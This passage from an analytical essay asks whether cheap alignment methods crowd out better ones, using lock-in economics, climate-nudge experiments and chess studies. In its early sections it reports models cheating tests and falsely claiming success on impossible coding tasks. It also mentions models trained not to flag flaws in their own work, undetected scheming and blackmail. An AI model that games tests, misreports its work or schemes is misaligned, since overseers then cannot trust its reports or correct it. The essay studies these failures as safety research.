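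Agents that share training data and internal parameters may also all make the same mistake. In an invented example, suppose people think there is a 20% chance that the next agent is scheming, and ten studies then find no sign of it. Each study never raises a false alarm but misses real scheming half the time. If the studies make their mistakes independently, the remaining chance of scheming is about 1 in 4,000. If all ten rely on the same assumption, so that they are right or wrong together, it is 1 in 9. People who wrongly treated the studies as independent would be far too confident, even if every study was competent and honestly reported.

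Other sciences recover from shared mistakes over time. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, but they abandoned the idea after new experiments and a new theory. In alignment, researchers may discover a shared mistake only when a misaligned system is deployed.

The paper's evidence that current models make such errors is suggestive but limited. It cites reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. Those failures were easy to catch, so they show that models produce misleading work under pressure but not that it gets past careful reviewers. The paper proposes a more direct test, in which agents work on research projects that people finished after the agents' training cutoff and reviewers compare the agents' conclusions with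 the known answers.

### Convincing but wrong

Abram Demski, in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, describes the same problem from a researcher's point of view. When he asked AI models in early 2025 for new proofs, he got plausible-looking arguments that assumed what they were supposed to prove. Better models still made errors, and these took him longer to find. Models have improved a great deal at mathematics since then, but a computer can check a finished proof, and no such checker exists for a strategy for aligning much stronger AI.

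Demski takes his main scenario from John Wentworth. A company asks an early but powerful AI system to work out how to align a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. The system returns a solution that looks good, but nobody can test it without building the superintelligence. Even if no system is scheming, the company can believe the problem is solved, make its AI much more powerful, and find out too late that the solution doesn't work.

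A commenter objected that an AI which produces bad safety ideas should also produce bad ideas for improving itself, so it would never become powerful enough to be dangerous. Demski replied that a company can quickly test whether a change makes a system more capable in the short run and discard it if it doesn't. Long-term effects are much harder to test, so the company would keep ideas with hidden faults. The commenter also pointed out that people can convince themselves they have solved alignment without any help from AI. That criticism is fair, but polished research from a trusted system would probably make the mistake more common.

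In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests that one cause is reinforcement learning, which penalises a model for pointing out problems in its own work and so teaches it not to mention them. Dai adds that an AI which tries hard and still gets the answer wrong may be harder to recognise as a danger than one that obviously isn't trying.

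### The case that automation makes better methods cheaper

Researchers who favour automation expect it to go beyond simple fixes. Anthropic had already run agents on a problem much closer to scalable oversight. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They scored the agents on the share of the performance gap recovered, where 1.0 means that the strong model does as well as one trained on the correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

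This weakens any simple division between cheap fixes that agents can find and better methods that they can't. Researchers can score an oversight method if they know the right answers and hide them from the overseer. Kenton and colleagues measured debate training this way, so agents could probably search for better versions of it, for example by trying different word limits for the critic. Such help might have shortened the eight years between the first debate proposal and that result.

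Carlsmith thinks agents can safely automate much of empirical alignment research first, and that people can then use that research to improve how they evaluate conceptual work. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight, how models generalise, and what happens inside them. He also expects companies to work hard on evaluation for commercial reasons, since they want AI that can do biology or business strategy, which, like conceptual alignment work, lack simple scores.

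Bowkis and colleagues agree that scalable oversight could help, but doubt that present versions are enough. Debate breaks a claim into steps that follow logically from one another, but a safety assessment has to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that may share the same flaws, and existing methods have no good way to do this. Agents can make the experiments cheaper, but people would still have to judge whether a method that worked on questions with known answers will work on questions without them.

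Harder problems also become easier to work on when attempts at them can be scored. Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that would take a few examples of a newly discovered fault and build a realistic test for it. They also warn that some faults may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days. In the deception run, five agents made more than 150 attempts in under 48 hours, or about 30 each. If each attempt had taken two days, each agent would have managed only one. Progress on such faults could therefore fall behind progress on capabilities, even if every fault had a benchmark.

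### A fixed research budget

Whether cheaper fixes take money away from harder work depends on how many more fixes a company wants. In this invented example, a company has 100 to spend on alignment research each year. It spends 50 on scored work, which buys 50 fixes at 1 each, and 50 on unscored work. Agents then cut the price of a fix to 0.1.

| Fixes the company now buys | Spending on scored work | Left for unscored work |
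|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 95 |
| 200 | 20 | 80 |
| 500 | 50 | 50 |
| 800 | 80 | 20 |

Unscored work gains money if the company buys less than ten times as many fixes as before, and loses money if it buys more. A company with a short list of known faults would soon run out of useful fixes and could spend most of the savings elsewhere. A company would be more likely to exceed the tenfold increase if each fix helped sell its product, or if customers and regulators kept adding benchmarks.

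The Anthropic study gives some reason to expect the first outcome for any fixed set of benchmarks, since its runs stopped within two days or when scores levelled off. Over several years the list would probably grow, because each new model needs testing and old benchmarks become too easy. The low score on sycophancy shows that a company could keep paying for a long time to try to fix a familiar fault.

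The tenfold figure assumes that the agents' work is the only cost of a fix. Suppose people must also spend 0.2 checking each one, which seems plausible given how much trouble Arcadia's researchers had reading their agents' output. A fix then costs 0.3, and unscored work starts to lose funding once the company buys about 167 fixes, little more than three times as many as before. The limit may matter even more for staff time than for money. Wen and colleagues describe human researchers as the bottleneck in alignment, so how much agents help depends on whether they free those researchers for other problems or leave them reviewing agents' work full-time.

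The company might also cut its budget. If it still wants only 50 fixes, it can reduce its total spending from 100 to 55 without taking anything from unscored work. If good test results persuade its managers to cut the budget to 40, unscored work gets 35, even though the company buys no more fixes than before.

If Carlsmith is right that automation also makes the harder research cheaper, a company could spend less on that research without slowing it. In the last row of the table, spending on unscored work falls from 50 to 20. The company would still get as much of that work done if agents cut its cost by 60%. The Anthropic study measured how much agents save on work that can be scored by a benchmark, but there is no comparable figure for work that people have to judge.

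## How an early method becomes expensive to leave

A cheap alignment method tends to improve as more developers use it, because engineers learn its quirks, write tools for it and publish what they find. A better method that arrives later has to compete with this accumulated work as well as with the original idea. This can lead to lock-in, where each user does better by staying with the established method than by switching alone, even if all of them would gain by switching together.

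### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model of lock-in in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In it, adopters choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it.

Suppose a good-enough alignment method is worth 10 to the first developer that uses it and a better method is worth 13. Each developer that adopts a method adds 1 to its value for the next. If both methods were available from the start, every developer would choose the better one. But suppose the better method isn't ready when the first five developers need one, so they take the good-enough method. That method is now worth 15 to the sixth developer, compared with 13 for the better one, so the sixth takes it too. The gap grows with each adoption, so no later developer chooses the better method.

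If developers also benefit from improvements made after they adopt a method, six users of the cheap method get 15 each, because each gains from the other five. Each would get 18 if all six moved to the better method, but a developer that moved alone would drop to 13. Moving together is worthwhile if switching costs each developer less than 3.

The subsidy needed to change developers' choices grows with every adopter. To win over the sixth developer, a government would have to add more than 2 to the value of the better method. After 20 adopters it would have to add more than 17, and a smaller subsidy would have no effect. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an earlier version of the paper, Arthur warns that a subsidy large enough to work may shift the whole market to the subsidized technology and drive out the established one.

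Arthur also let adopters have different tastes and arrive in an unpredictable order. Suppose half of all developers are cautious and value the two methods as above, while the other half are in a hurry and value the cheap method at 12 and the better one at 10. Even cautious developers will choose the cheap method once it is four adopters ahead, and even hurried developers will choose the better one once it is three ahead. After either lead is reached, every later developer makes the same choice.

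If the good-enough method wins once it leads by c adopters and the better one wins once it leads by b, the good-enough method's chance of winning is b ÷ (b + c). Here b is 3 and c is 4, so the chance is 3 ÷ 7, or about 43%, although the better method is worth more on average. If the good-enough method starts two adopters ahead because it was ready sooner, its chance rises to 5 ÷ 7, or about 71%. Predicting the winner therefore requires knowing the order in which developers arrive as well as their preferences.

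The model depends on each new adopter adding to the method's value. If the benefit stopped after the second adopter, the cheap method would never be worth more than 12 to a cautious developer, who would still choose the better one. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market when the gains from experience run out. He also assumes that adopters cannot wait and that they keep whatever they choose, assumptions that fit power stations better than language models.

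### Light-water reactors

Robin Cowan applied this reasoning to nuclear power in his 1990 study *Nuclear Power Reactors*. Most power reactors use ordinary water, called light water, to carry heat from the fuel and slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. The main alternatives used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or a gas coolant with graphite to slow the neutrons.

The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and chose light water. Its first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, went to sea in January 1955. Shippingport, the first full-scale civil nuclear plant in the United States, started up in December 1957 with a reactor developed from the naval programme. A power station on land needs a compact reactor much less, but light water already had trained engineers, suppliers and operating experience. In the mid-1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse extended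 light water's lead by selling about a dozen plants at fixed prices, at a heavy loss.

In the first years of civil nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Britain opened a gas-cooled station at Calder Hall in 1956, and France built gas-cooled reactors too, but switched from its own design to light water in 1969. Light-water reactors now make up more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors. Drawing on Cowan, the magazine attributes the choice of light water largely to factors outside the technology and says governments played a leading role.

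There is much less evidence that one of the other designs was better. Heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium, which saves the cost of enriching it. Some gas-cooled designs heat up slowly if they lose their coolant, so operators have more time to respond. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. But gas-cooled plants also had serious problems. Work on Britain's Dungeness B began in 1965, and the station didn't produce power until 1983. Fort St. Vrain, an American gas-cooled plant, closed in 1989 after years of poor performance. These failures could mean that the design was worse or that it had received too little development, and we can't tell which from the operating record.

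Some countries did build reactors that don't use light water. Canada built its whole fleet around heavy water and exported the design. China began commercial operation of a new kind of gas-cooled reactor in December 2023. Both governments supported these designs for many years, but neither design has come close to displacing light water elsewhere.

### Spraying and the neighbour's insects

The evidence for lock-in is different in farming, where a method can become more attractive to one farmer because the neighbours use it. In *Sprayed to Death* (1996), Cowan and Philip Gunby used Arthur's theory to explain why chemical spraying remained the main way to control pests. It competed mainly with integrated pest management, in which farmers monitor their fields, protect the insects that eat pests, and spray selectively when there are enough pests to justify it.

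Spraying kills many of those helpful insects along with the pests, and both the chemicals and the insects move between fields. A farmer who gives up routine spraying while the neighbours continue may therefore have too few predators to control the pests. That farmer is in much the same position as the sixth developer, who would do better with the other method if enough people used it. Spraying can also increase the need for spraying, because the surviving pests pass on their resistance and have fewer natural enemies.

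In *Community Action and Pest Control*, Davis and Harrison (1998) describe pests as a shared problem and note that a region often gains by coordinating its response. The number of pests at which spraying pays for one farm can differ from the number at which it pays for the region. Davis and Harrison were surprised that nobody had studied what makes farmers cooperate or stops them.

How much better is integrated pest management? Cowan and Gunby themselves refer only to "many claims" that spraying is inferior to it. The National Research Council's *Ecologically Based Pest Management* (1996) gives reasons to doubt that heavy spraying can last, including resistance in many major pests and outbreaks that pesticides cause or make worse. The evidence from field trials is more modest. *Some Aspects of Enhancing Natural Pest Control* reviews trials of one core practice, spraying only when pest numbers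 pass a threshold:

- **Yield:** two of four randomised, replicated trials found yields similar to those under conventional spraying, and the other two had mixed results.
- **Profit:** two of three such trials found similar profits, and the third found that the effect varied between sites and years.
- **Costs:** nine studies found that farmers needed fewer applications, and three found or predicted lower production costs.

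The review rates the certainty of this evidence at only 30%. A method that gives about the same profit with fewer chemicals is probably better for society, since people outside the farm bear some of the harm from pesticides, but it gives an individual farmer much less reason to change. The trials tested only part of the full method, and they can't show what would happen if a whole region changed at once.

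Some regions did change, and Cowan and Gunby drew on cases from Texas and Israel. Texas cotton growers began moving away from routine spraying after a major pest became resistant to the available insecticides in the late 1960s. Arizona cotton growers later adopted a programme against whitefly that combined pest counts, natural enemies and selective insecticides. But Peshin and Pimentel, who edited a survey of the field, report that farmers had not widely adopted the more complex practices after four decades of programmes. Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands cut pesticide use substantially, partly by using low-dose pesticides, which reduced the harm from chemical control without requiring farmers to abandon it.

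### Whether lock-in is rare

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think economists have been far too ready to find lock-in. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they accept that early choices often have lasting effects, but argue that most of these effects are not evidence of market failure. An early choice may have been as good as any other, or it may have turned out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. They count it as a market failure only if somebody could have known of a better path and a feasible way to reach it would have been worth the cost. They knew of no convincing case in which market activity had sustained such an error.

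One of their main examples is the contest between the Betamax and VHS video formats, in which Betamax's early lead didn't protect it from a product that buyers preferred. Betamax came first and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS had a larger cassette and could record for longer, which buyers cared about. It was outselling Betamax within months of its American launch, and by more than two to one by the middle of 1979. This history contradicts the account people often give, that VHS was an inferior technology that got ahead by luck.

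Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that Arthur's model leaves out developers' expectations about later adopters and an owner's ability to subsidize early ones. If the sixth developer in the invented example expects at least three others to follow it, and will benefit from their improvements, the better method is worth at least 16 to it, compared with 15 for the cheap one. An owner of the better method could also pay the sixth developer a little over 2 to adopt it, the seventh a little over 1 and the eighth a token amount. The ninth would then choose it without payment. The owner could charge later developers slightly less than the method's growing advantage and recover its costs by about the eleventh. Lock-in can persist only if nobody who knows the better method is better can profit from that knowledge.

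The reactor case mostly fails Liebowitz and Margolis's test. When utilities chose light water, nobody knew how the other designs would perform after decades of investment, and nobody knows now. They call the claim that another design would have been better "hypothetical path dependence" and point out that no evidence could prove or refute it. The history also complicates their remedy. General Electric and Westinghouse subsidised early buyers, as the owner in the example does, but the navy had already paid for much of light water's lead. Governments shaped this market from the beginning, and Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concede that less is known about lock-in outside private markets. There is good evidence that an early military choice decided which reactor won, but little evidence that another reactor would have been better.

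Pest control is a better candidate. One farmer's spraying harms neighbours, who usually cannot charge for the damage. Nobody owns the better method, so there is no owner to pay farmers to switch first. *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management* (2000) contrasts chemicals, which companies sell and promote, with integrated pest management, which is closer to a public good and needs public support. Some regions did switch, so an alternative was feasible there. Whether switching would be worthwhile elsewhere depends on the cost of organising farmers, which Liebowitz and Margolis would rightly count, and on benefits that the trials measured poorly.

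Their standard of proof is hard to meet in alignment, because a method that nobody uses at scale produces little evidence of how well it would work at scale. Lock-in could therefore be fairly common even if proven cases are rare, but that doesn't justify assuming that an unused method must be better.

### What could lock in an alignment method

The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* discusses three conditions that the economic historian Paul David identified as favouring lock-in: parts that have to work together, returns that rise with use, and investments that are hard to reverse. AI development has all three to some degree.

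The parts of a company's training pipeline depend on one another, so replacing one can mean adjusting the rest. The instructions to raters affect the reward model, which affects what the language model learns, which affects the tests the company needs. Staff who have spent years learning why reward models fail will also get better results at first from a familiar method than from a new one. A manager who compares the two after a month's trial may mostly be measuring this difference in experience.

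Benchmarks can add to an early method's advantage, because developers refine their current methods until the scores improve. A new method that prevents hidden faults may score worse at first, and its benefits won't be visible until somebody develops new tests.

But AI developers gain much less than railways do from making the same choice as each other. Connecting railways benefit from sharing a track gauge because trains can run from one to the other. Customers have no similar reason to care whether two companies' chatbots had the same training. Developers learn from each other's papers, tools and former employees, but they can often use that knowledge in a new method too. The debate training at Google DeepMind, for instance, used reinforcement learning and an AI judge, both of which companies already had.

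A company's own switching costs also differ from the coordination problem in Arthur's model. Suppose its current pipeline costs 5 to run for each new model, and a replacement would cost 3 to run but 12 to set up. If both worked equally well, switching would save the company money only if it ran the pipeline on more than six new models. Software companies make a similar calculation when they consider rewriting old code in a memory-safe language, which rules out some common security bugs. The cost of switching can delay a change for years without the kind of lock-in that Liebowitz and Margolis dispute.

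AI companies also get frequent chances to reconsider their methods. A reactor may run for 40 years or more, whereas a company often replaces its leading model within a year. It can keep selling the old model while it tests a different method on the next one.

### How often companies have changed their training

Since OpenAI described InstructGPT in early 2022, leading developers have made several large changes to how they train models after the initial stage:

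| When | Developer | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Anthropic | A model's ratings, guided by written principles, replaced human ratings of harmfulness |
| July 2024 | Meta | Llama 3.1 learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without the reinforcement learning used for Llama 2 |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Reasoning models learned the text of safety rules and how to reason about them before answering |
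| January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 learned to give the most helpful answer that was still safe, instead of either complying fully or refusing |

The last change replaced an established safety method, even though OpenAI had years of experience with it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 explains that earlier training taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then to help or refuse. This worked poorly for questions that could serve both harmless and harmful purposes, such as some questions about biology. The new method judges the safety of the answer instead of trying to infer the user's intent.

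Anthropic's training fixes for blackmail, which Leike described, also took only a few months. Companies that can change their training this fast do not seem to be stuck with their existing pipelines.

However, most of these changes added to the existing approach or altered one part of it. Anthropic's 2022 method still used human ratings for helpfulness. After R1's reasoning training, DeepSeek trained it further with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Companies have changed who judges an answer, what standard the judge applies and how the model learns from the judgement. But for work without a checkable answer, they still mostly train models towards answers that a person or another model approves of. That could be a deeper form of lock-in, but it could equally mean that nobody has found anything better.

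The changes were also attractive for commercial reasons. AI ratings cost less than human ones, Meta's method was simpler to run, and training on checkable problems made models much more capable. GPT-5's training reduced needless refusals, which annoy customers. None of these examples shows that a company would adopt a method that made its model slower or less capable to prevent faults its tests can't detect. They do suggest that if a company declines such a method, it is more likely because the return is low, or because the company doubts the method works, than because the pipeline is hard to change.

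Regulation could make methods harder to change. Suppose a regulator requires every model to pass a fixed set of tests, and auditors and insurers adopt the same set. A company whose new method prevents more hidden faults but does slightly worse on those tests would have to persuade the regulator, auditors and insurers before it could sell its model. A rule that prescribed a particular training method would be worse, because even a company with strong evidence for a replacement would need a change in the law. Regulators can reduce this risk by reviewing the tests regularly and accepting other evidence that a model is at least as safe.

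## Whether a small fix weakens support for a large one

The history of reactors or pest control can't show what would have happened if the established method had never existed. Experiments can come closer, because researchers can offer a small fix to some people, withhold it from others, and compare how much each group supports a larger one. Most of the relevant experiments are about climate policy.

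### A nudge and a carbon tax

In 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on whether a nudge reduces support for a carbon tax. A nudge steers people towards a choice without forcing it on them. This one would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. The tax would charge $40 per ton of carbon dioxide and cut emissions much more than the nudge, but people would have to pay it.

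In the first experiment, 201 Americans read about both policies and imagined that they were policymakers. Half of them could introduce the tax or do nothing. The other half could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the first group, 70% chose the tax, compared with 55% in the second.

Some later experiments used retirement saving instead of climate change, with automatic enrolment in a pension plan as the nudge and a higher social security tax as the larger measure. In others, people decided on one policy before they saw the other.

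| Respondents | Policies | Support for tax, alone or first | Support for tax, with nudge or after it | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online | Carbon tax, green nudge | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| 401 online | The same | 72% | 63% | No |
| 399 online | The same, stressing the tax's cost | 46% | 38% | No |
| 402 online | The same, stressing the tax's cost | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| 400 online | Carbon tax, pension nudge | 44% | 44% | No |
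| 409 online | Carbon tax, green nudge, one after the other | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| 401 online | Social security tax, pension nudge, one after the other | 59% | 41% | Yes |
| 321 policy graduates | Carbon tax, green nudge, one after the other | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| 320 policy graduates | Social security tax, pension nudge, one after the other | 64% | 54% | No |
| 379 online | Carbon tax, green nudge, one after the other | 70% | 60% | No |

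Support for the tax fell in all nine comparisons where the nudge and the tax dealt with the same problem. Four of the falls could have been chance on their own, but a fall in all nine is hard to explain by chance. When the researchers combined their climate experiments, the average fall was 0.3 standard deviations, or about 15 percentage points for a policy that half of people support. The same team ran all six experiments.

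Two results count against the explanation that people simply dislike introducing two policies at once. A pension nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, and considering the tax first didn't reduce support for the green nudge, which stayed at about 86%.

Hagmann and colleagues think the nudge gives people false hope that a problem can be solved at little cost. On average, people in the first experiment rated the two policies about equally effective, although the tax would do far more. But the nudge also reduced support for the tax among people who knew the tax was more effective, so false hope doesn't fully explain the effect. These people may have wanted an excuse to avoid an expensive policy.

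The last experiment tested whether extra information could prevent the fall in support for the carbon tax. One group read that green nudges change the behaviour of only some households, that home electricity causes a small share of emissions, and that the nudge would therefore achieve very little. In this group, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of people who saw the nudge without this message. Another group read that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes, and 73% supported the carbon tax. Neither message clearly changed support for the nudge.

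The warning is an easy remedy, and it let people keep the nudge. The effect of the message about revenue is harder to interpret, because the message might have made the tax more popular even among people who had never heard of the nudge, and the researchers had no such group for comparison.

All of these decisions were hypothetical, and the online respondents earned 50 cents for a survey of about five minutes. A fall in support also matters only if it changes what a government does. In a referendum, a fall from 61% to 43% would defeat the tax, but a fall from 76% to 59% would not. If the nudge cuts emissions by 1 unit and the tax would cut them by 20, introducing the nudge raises expected emissions only if it lowers the tax's chance of passing by more than five percentage points.

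### Small steps at home

People may also become less willing to support a large measure after taking a small step themselves. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, tested this in survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. He asked some of them to report what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear plant shut down. These people were less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. Werfel's explanation is that household action makes people feel that enough progress has been made.

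He assigned people to the two groups at random, so both had probably saved about the same amount of energy. The difference between the groups came from having to think about those savings. In a company, the equivalent might be a review that lists every safety measure already in place just before managers discuss the budget for new ones.

A survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand found a similar effect. Some of the owners first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste. Reading this lowered their support for climate policy in farming and had less effect on support for policies to protect wildlife, according to Landcare Research, a research institute. The paper on the survey, *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022), notes that national policy often has more potential to cut emissions than household measures do.

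Other researchers have found the effect less often. *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman and colleagues, 2021) reports that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only when the researchers described a policy as costing individuals rather than industry. This fits the carbon tax experiments, where the large measure would have cost the respondents money. But stressing that cost didn't reliably make support fall further, so the size of the cost may matter less than who pays it.

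How people describe the small step may matter too. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting small actions as steps towards the higher goal of limiting climate change. The developers of RLHF did something similar when they described it as a first step towards scalable oversight. The description probably helps only while people still remember the goal.

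### When the small fix is frightening

The main evidence against substitution comes from research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space. One proposal is to spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere. This would be quick and fairly cheap, but it would leave greenhouse gases in place and could have serious side effects. Critics have long worried that even discussing geoengineering would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

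Merk et al. (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, tested this with real money. They gave people in Germany €10 each to keep or spend on €1 carbon offsets, each of which cut carbon dioxide by 50 kg. Everyone first read about climate change, and one group also read about spraying particles. That group bought 4.6 offsets on average, compared with 4.0 for people who had read only the basic text and 4.2 for a third group, who had read a longer text about climate change.

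These differences were not statistically significant. After the researchers controlled for other factors, people who had read about spraying bought significantly more offsets than those who had read the basic text, by about 0.8. But the researchers measured several of those factors after people had read the texts, so the texts may have affected them too. The analysis also included only 658 of the 1,262 people who finished, mainly because many had gone through the material too fast to have read it properly. The evidence for an increase is therefore weak, but the evidence against a large fall is better, because even the unadjusted figures make a fall of more than about 4% unlikely.

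The carbon tax gives a more direct comparison with the nudge experiments. In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021), 1,571 American adults said how they would vote on a tax of $15 a ton, which would cost the average person about $10 a month. Support was 68.7% among those who had read about geoengineering and 65.5% among those who had not. This difference could also be chance, and it became significant only when the researchers added controls, including an opinion about the tax that participants gave after the voting question. Still, reading about geoengineering is unlikely to have lowered support by more than about 1.5 percentage points, while the nudge lowered it by between 8 and 19 points.

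The whole increase came from people who value equality and collective action, most of whom supported the tax anyway. Among people who favour hierarchy, support was about 46% with or without the information. An average can therefore hide that a small fix affects only one side of a dispute.

In the largest study, Merk and Wagner showed messages to about 340,000 people on Facebook and measured whether they would support the work of an American environmental organisation. Mentioning geoengineering did little to raise or lower support, except when the messengers or the wording were extreme.

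But geoengineering can reduce support for cutting emissions when people expect a lot from it. Cherry and colleagues cite an experiment by Raimi and others in which support fell when the researchers presented geoengineering as a major solution to climate change. They also cite a finding that learning about ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air can lower that support. Carbon removal is probably less alarming to most people than spraying particles into the upper atmosphere.

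These results conflict less with the nudge experiments than they appear to, because most of the geoengineering studies told people about a technique without letting them choose it. In the nudge experiments, reading about the small fix had little effect by itself. When people could choose only the carbon tax or nothing, 45% of those who had read about the green nudge supported the tax, compared with 44% of those who had read about the pension nudge. Support for the tax fell to 26% when the green nudge was also an option.

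About 80% of people supported the nudge, whereas many are afraid of geoengineering. Merk and colleagues think some participants bought more offsets to make geoengineering less likely. A cheap fix that people would rather avoid may strengthen support for the alternative.

### A good move that hides a better one

In the climate experiments, people knew about the larger measure and had to decide whether to support it. A familiar solution can also prevent people from noticing that a better one exists, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect.

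Abraham Luchins showed in 1942, using puzzles about water jugs, that a familiar method can keep people from seeing a better one. In an example from *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014), people have jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units and must measure out 100. They can fill the largest jug, then pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jug once and the 3-unit jug twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several puzzles of this kind, Luchins gave people jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. Many used the old method again (49 − 23 − 3 − 3) and missed the obvious answer, 23 − 3. When he gave them a puzzle that only a short method could solve, many said it was impossible.

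Chess players make the same kind of mistake. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) recorded the eye movements of strong players as they looked for the shortest way to win from a set position. The position allowed a five-move checkmate that every good player knows, the smothered mate, and a less familiar checkmate in three moves.

The five players who saw this position all found the smothered mate. They said they were looking for a shorter win and then said there was none, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the three-move win. A second group saw the same position with one bishop moved, which made the smothered mate impossible, and all of them found the shorter win. When the researchers told the first group that the shorter win had been possible in their position too,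 the players were shocked, and one insisted that it must have been a different problem.

In an earlier experiment with the same two positions, the effect depended on skill. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, report that half of the International Masters, 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, the weakest group, found the three-move win. All of them found it when the smothered mate was impossible. When both wins were available, each group did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did with only the three-move win available, a gap at which the weaker player almost never wins a game. The familiar idea also kept distracting players after it had stopped working. Experts who had first seen the position with both wins took about twice as long to solve the other position as experts who had not.

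A familiar move has to be fairly good to have this effect. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested 17 experts and 17 novices on positions with a tempting familiar move and a better move elsewhere on the board. In one position the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. In three others it was a blunder, and no expert chose it. The experts who found the best move in the first position gradually stopped looking at the familiar one, while those who missed it didn't.

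This resembles the earlier invented example in which a cheap alignment method did the most harm when it was just good enough for the developer to choose it, but the mechanism is different. The developer knew about the better method and declined to pay for it, whereas the chess players wanted a better solution and believed they were looking for one. Sheridan and Reingold used only one position with a good familiar move, so their result shows that the quality of the familiar move matters but not exactly how much.

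Bilalić and McLeod describe a similar mistake in radiology, where a radiologist who finds one abnormality on a chest X-ray can miss a second that they would have spotted easily by itself. An engineer who has just fixed a fault is more like this radiologist than like a chess player, because neither the engineer nor the radiologist has been told that there is anything more to find.

### From individuals to organisations

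The nudge also affected people trained in policy. The policy graduates in the carbon tax experiments were 641 alumni of a public policy school at Carnegie Mellon University, and just over half had held jobs that influenced policy. Support for both taxes fell significantly among this group. But only about one in seven of the alumni contacted completed the survey, and they answered as individuals about hypothetical decisions.

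An organisation may behave better or worse than its members. Merk et al. point out that their results don't rule out a reduction in effort by policymakers or interest groups. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, an essay on Wagner's website, calls crowding out "clearly real" and says vested interests will use geoengineering as another reason to do too little about emissions. An oil company has more to gain from that argument than a person deciding how to spend €10. But Cherry and colleagues mention theoretical models in which the threat that somebody will use geoengineering gives countries a reason to cut emissions now.

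Organisations can also put several people on the same problem. If each International Master has a 50% chance of seeing the three-move win, and their chances are independent, at least one of five will see it 97% of the time. For Masters, who each have an 18% chance, this falls to 63%. Five Candidate Masters might all miss it. Independence is unlikely in a field where most people learned the same method, so a larger team may help less than a few people who deliberately work as if that method weren't available.

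AI developers are probably more like the people who could choose the nudge than the people who read about geoengineering. They already use RLHF and generally like it, and they would bear much of the burden of a slower method. They also know more about RLHF's faults than survey respondents knew about green electricity's, which should make false hope less likely. The chess results apply less directly, since researchers have known about debate and amplification for years. Those results are more relevant to methods nobody has thought of yet.

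The warning about the nudge worked because researchers could truthfully say that the nudge would do very little. A safety team can warn managers that a cheap alignment method leaves some faults that the developer's tests miss, but it can't say how many, so its warning may be much less persuasive.

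## How to test for substitution in AI development

The carbon tax experiments could measure substitution because they controlled who had the nudge as an option. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on alignment methods. Once a company has a cheap method, we can see what it spends on a better one, but not what it would have spent without the cheap one.

Suppose a company's spending on scalable oversight rises from $10 million to $20 million in the three years after it adopts a cheap method. The company's accounts alone don't show whether the method displaced spending or added to it. If spending would have reached $30 million without the method, it displaced $10 million. If spending would have reached only $15 million, the method added $5 million.

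Researchers therefore need to make a comparison and write down in advance what each view predicts. Sufficiency means that the good-enough method needs no improvement.

| What to measure | Substitution | Stepping stone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the better method | Lower than it would have been | Higher than it would have been | Lower, with few failures left to prevent |
| Publications | More refinements of the cheap method, fewer papers on the better one | More papers on the better method, many of them building on the cheap one | Fewer papers on the better method, and tests that keep finding little wrong |
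| Staffing | People leave the better method for the cheap one or for products | People trained on the cheap method move to the better one | People move to unrelated problems |
| Adoption | Companies leave a better method unused although it would prevent serious failures | Companies adopt the better method sooner | Companies leave the better method unused and lose nothing |

Spending and staffing would look much the same under substitution as under sufficiency, so budgets alone aren't enough to tell which is happening. Telling them apart also requires looking for failures that ordinary tests miss, for instance by giving experts plenty of time to check a random sample of the system's work.

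### A survey that hides the cheap method from some people

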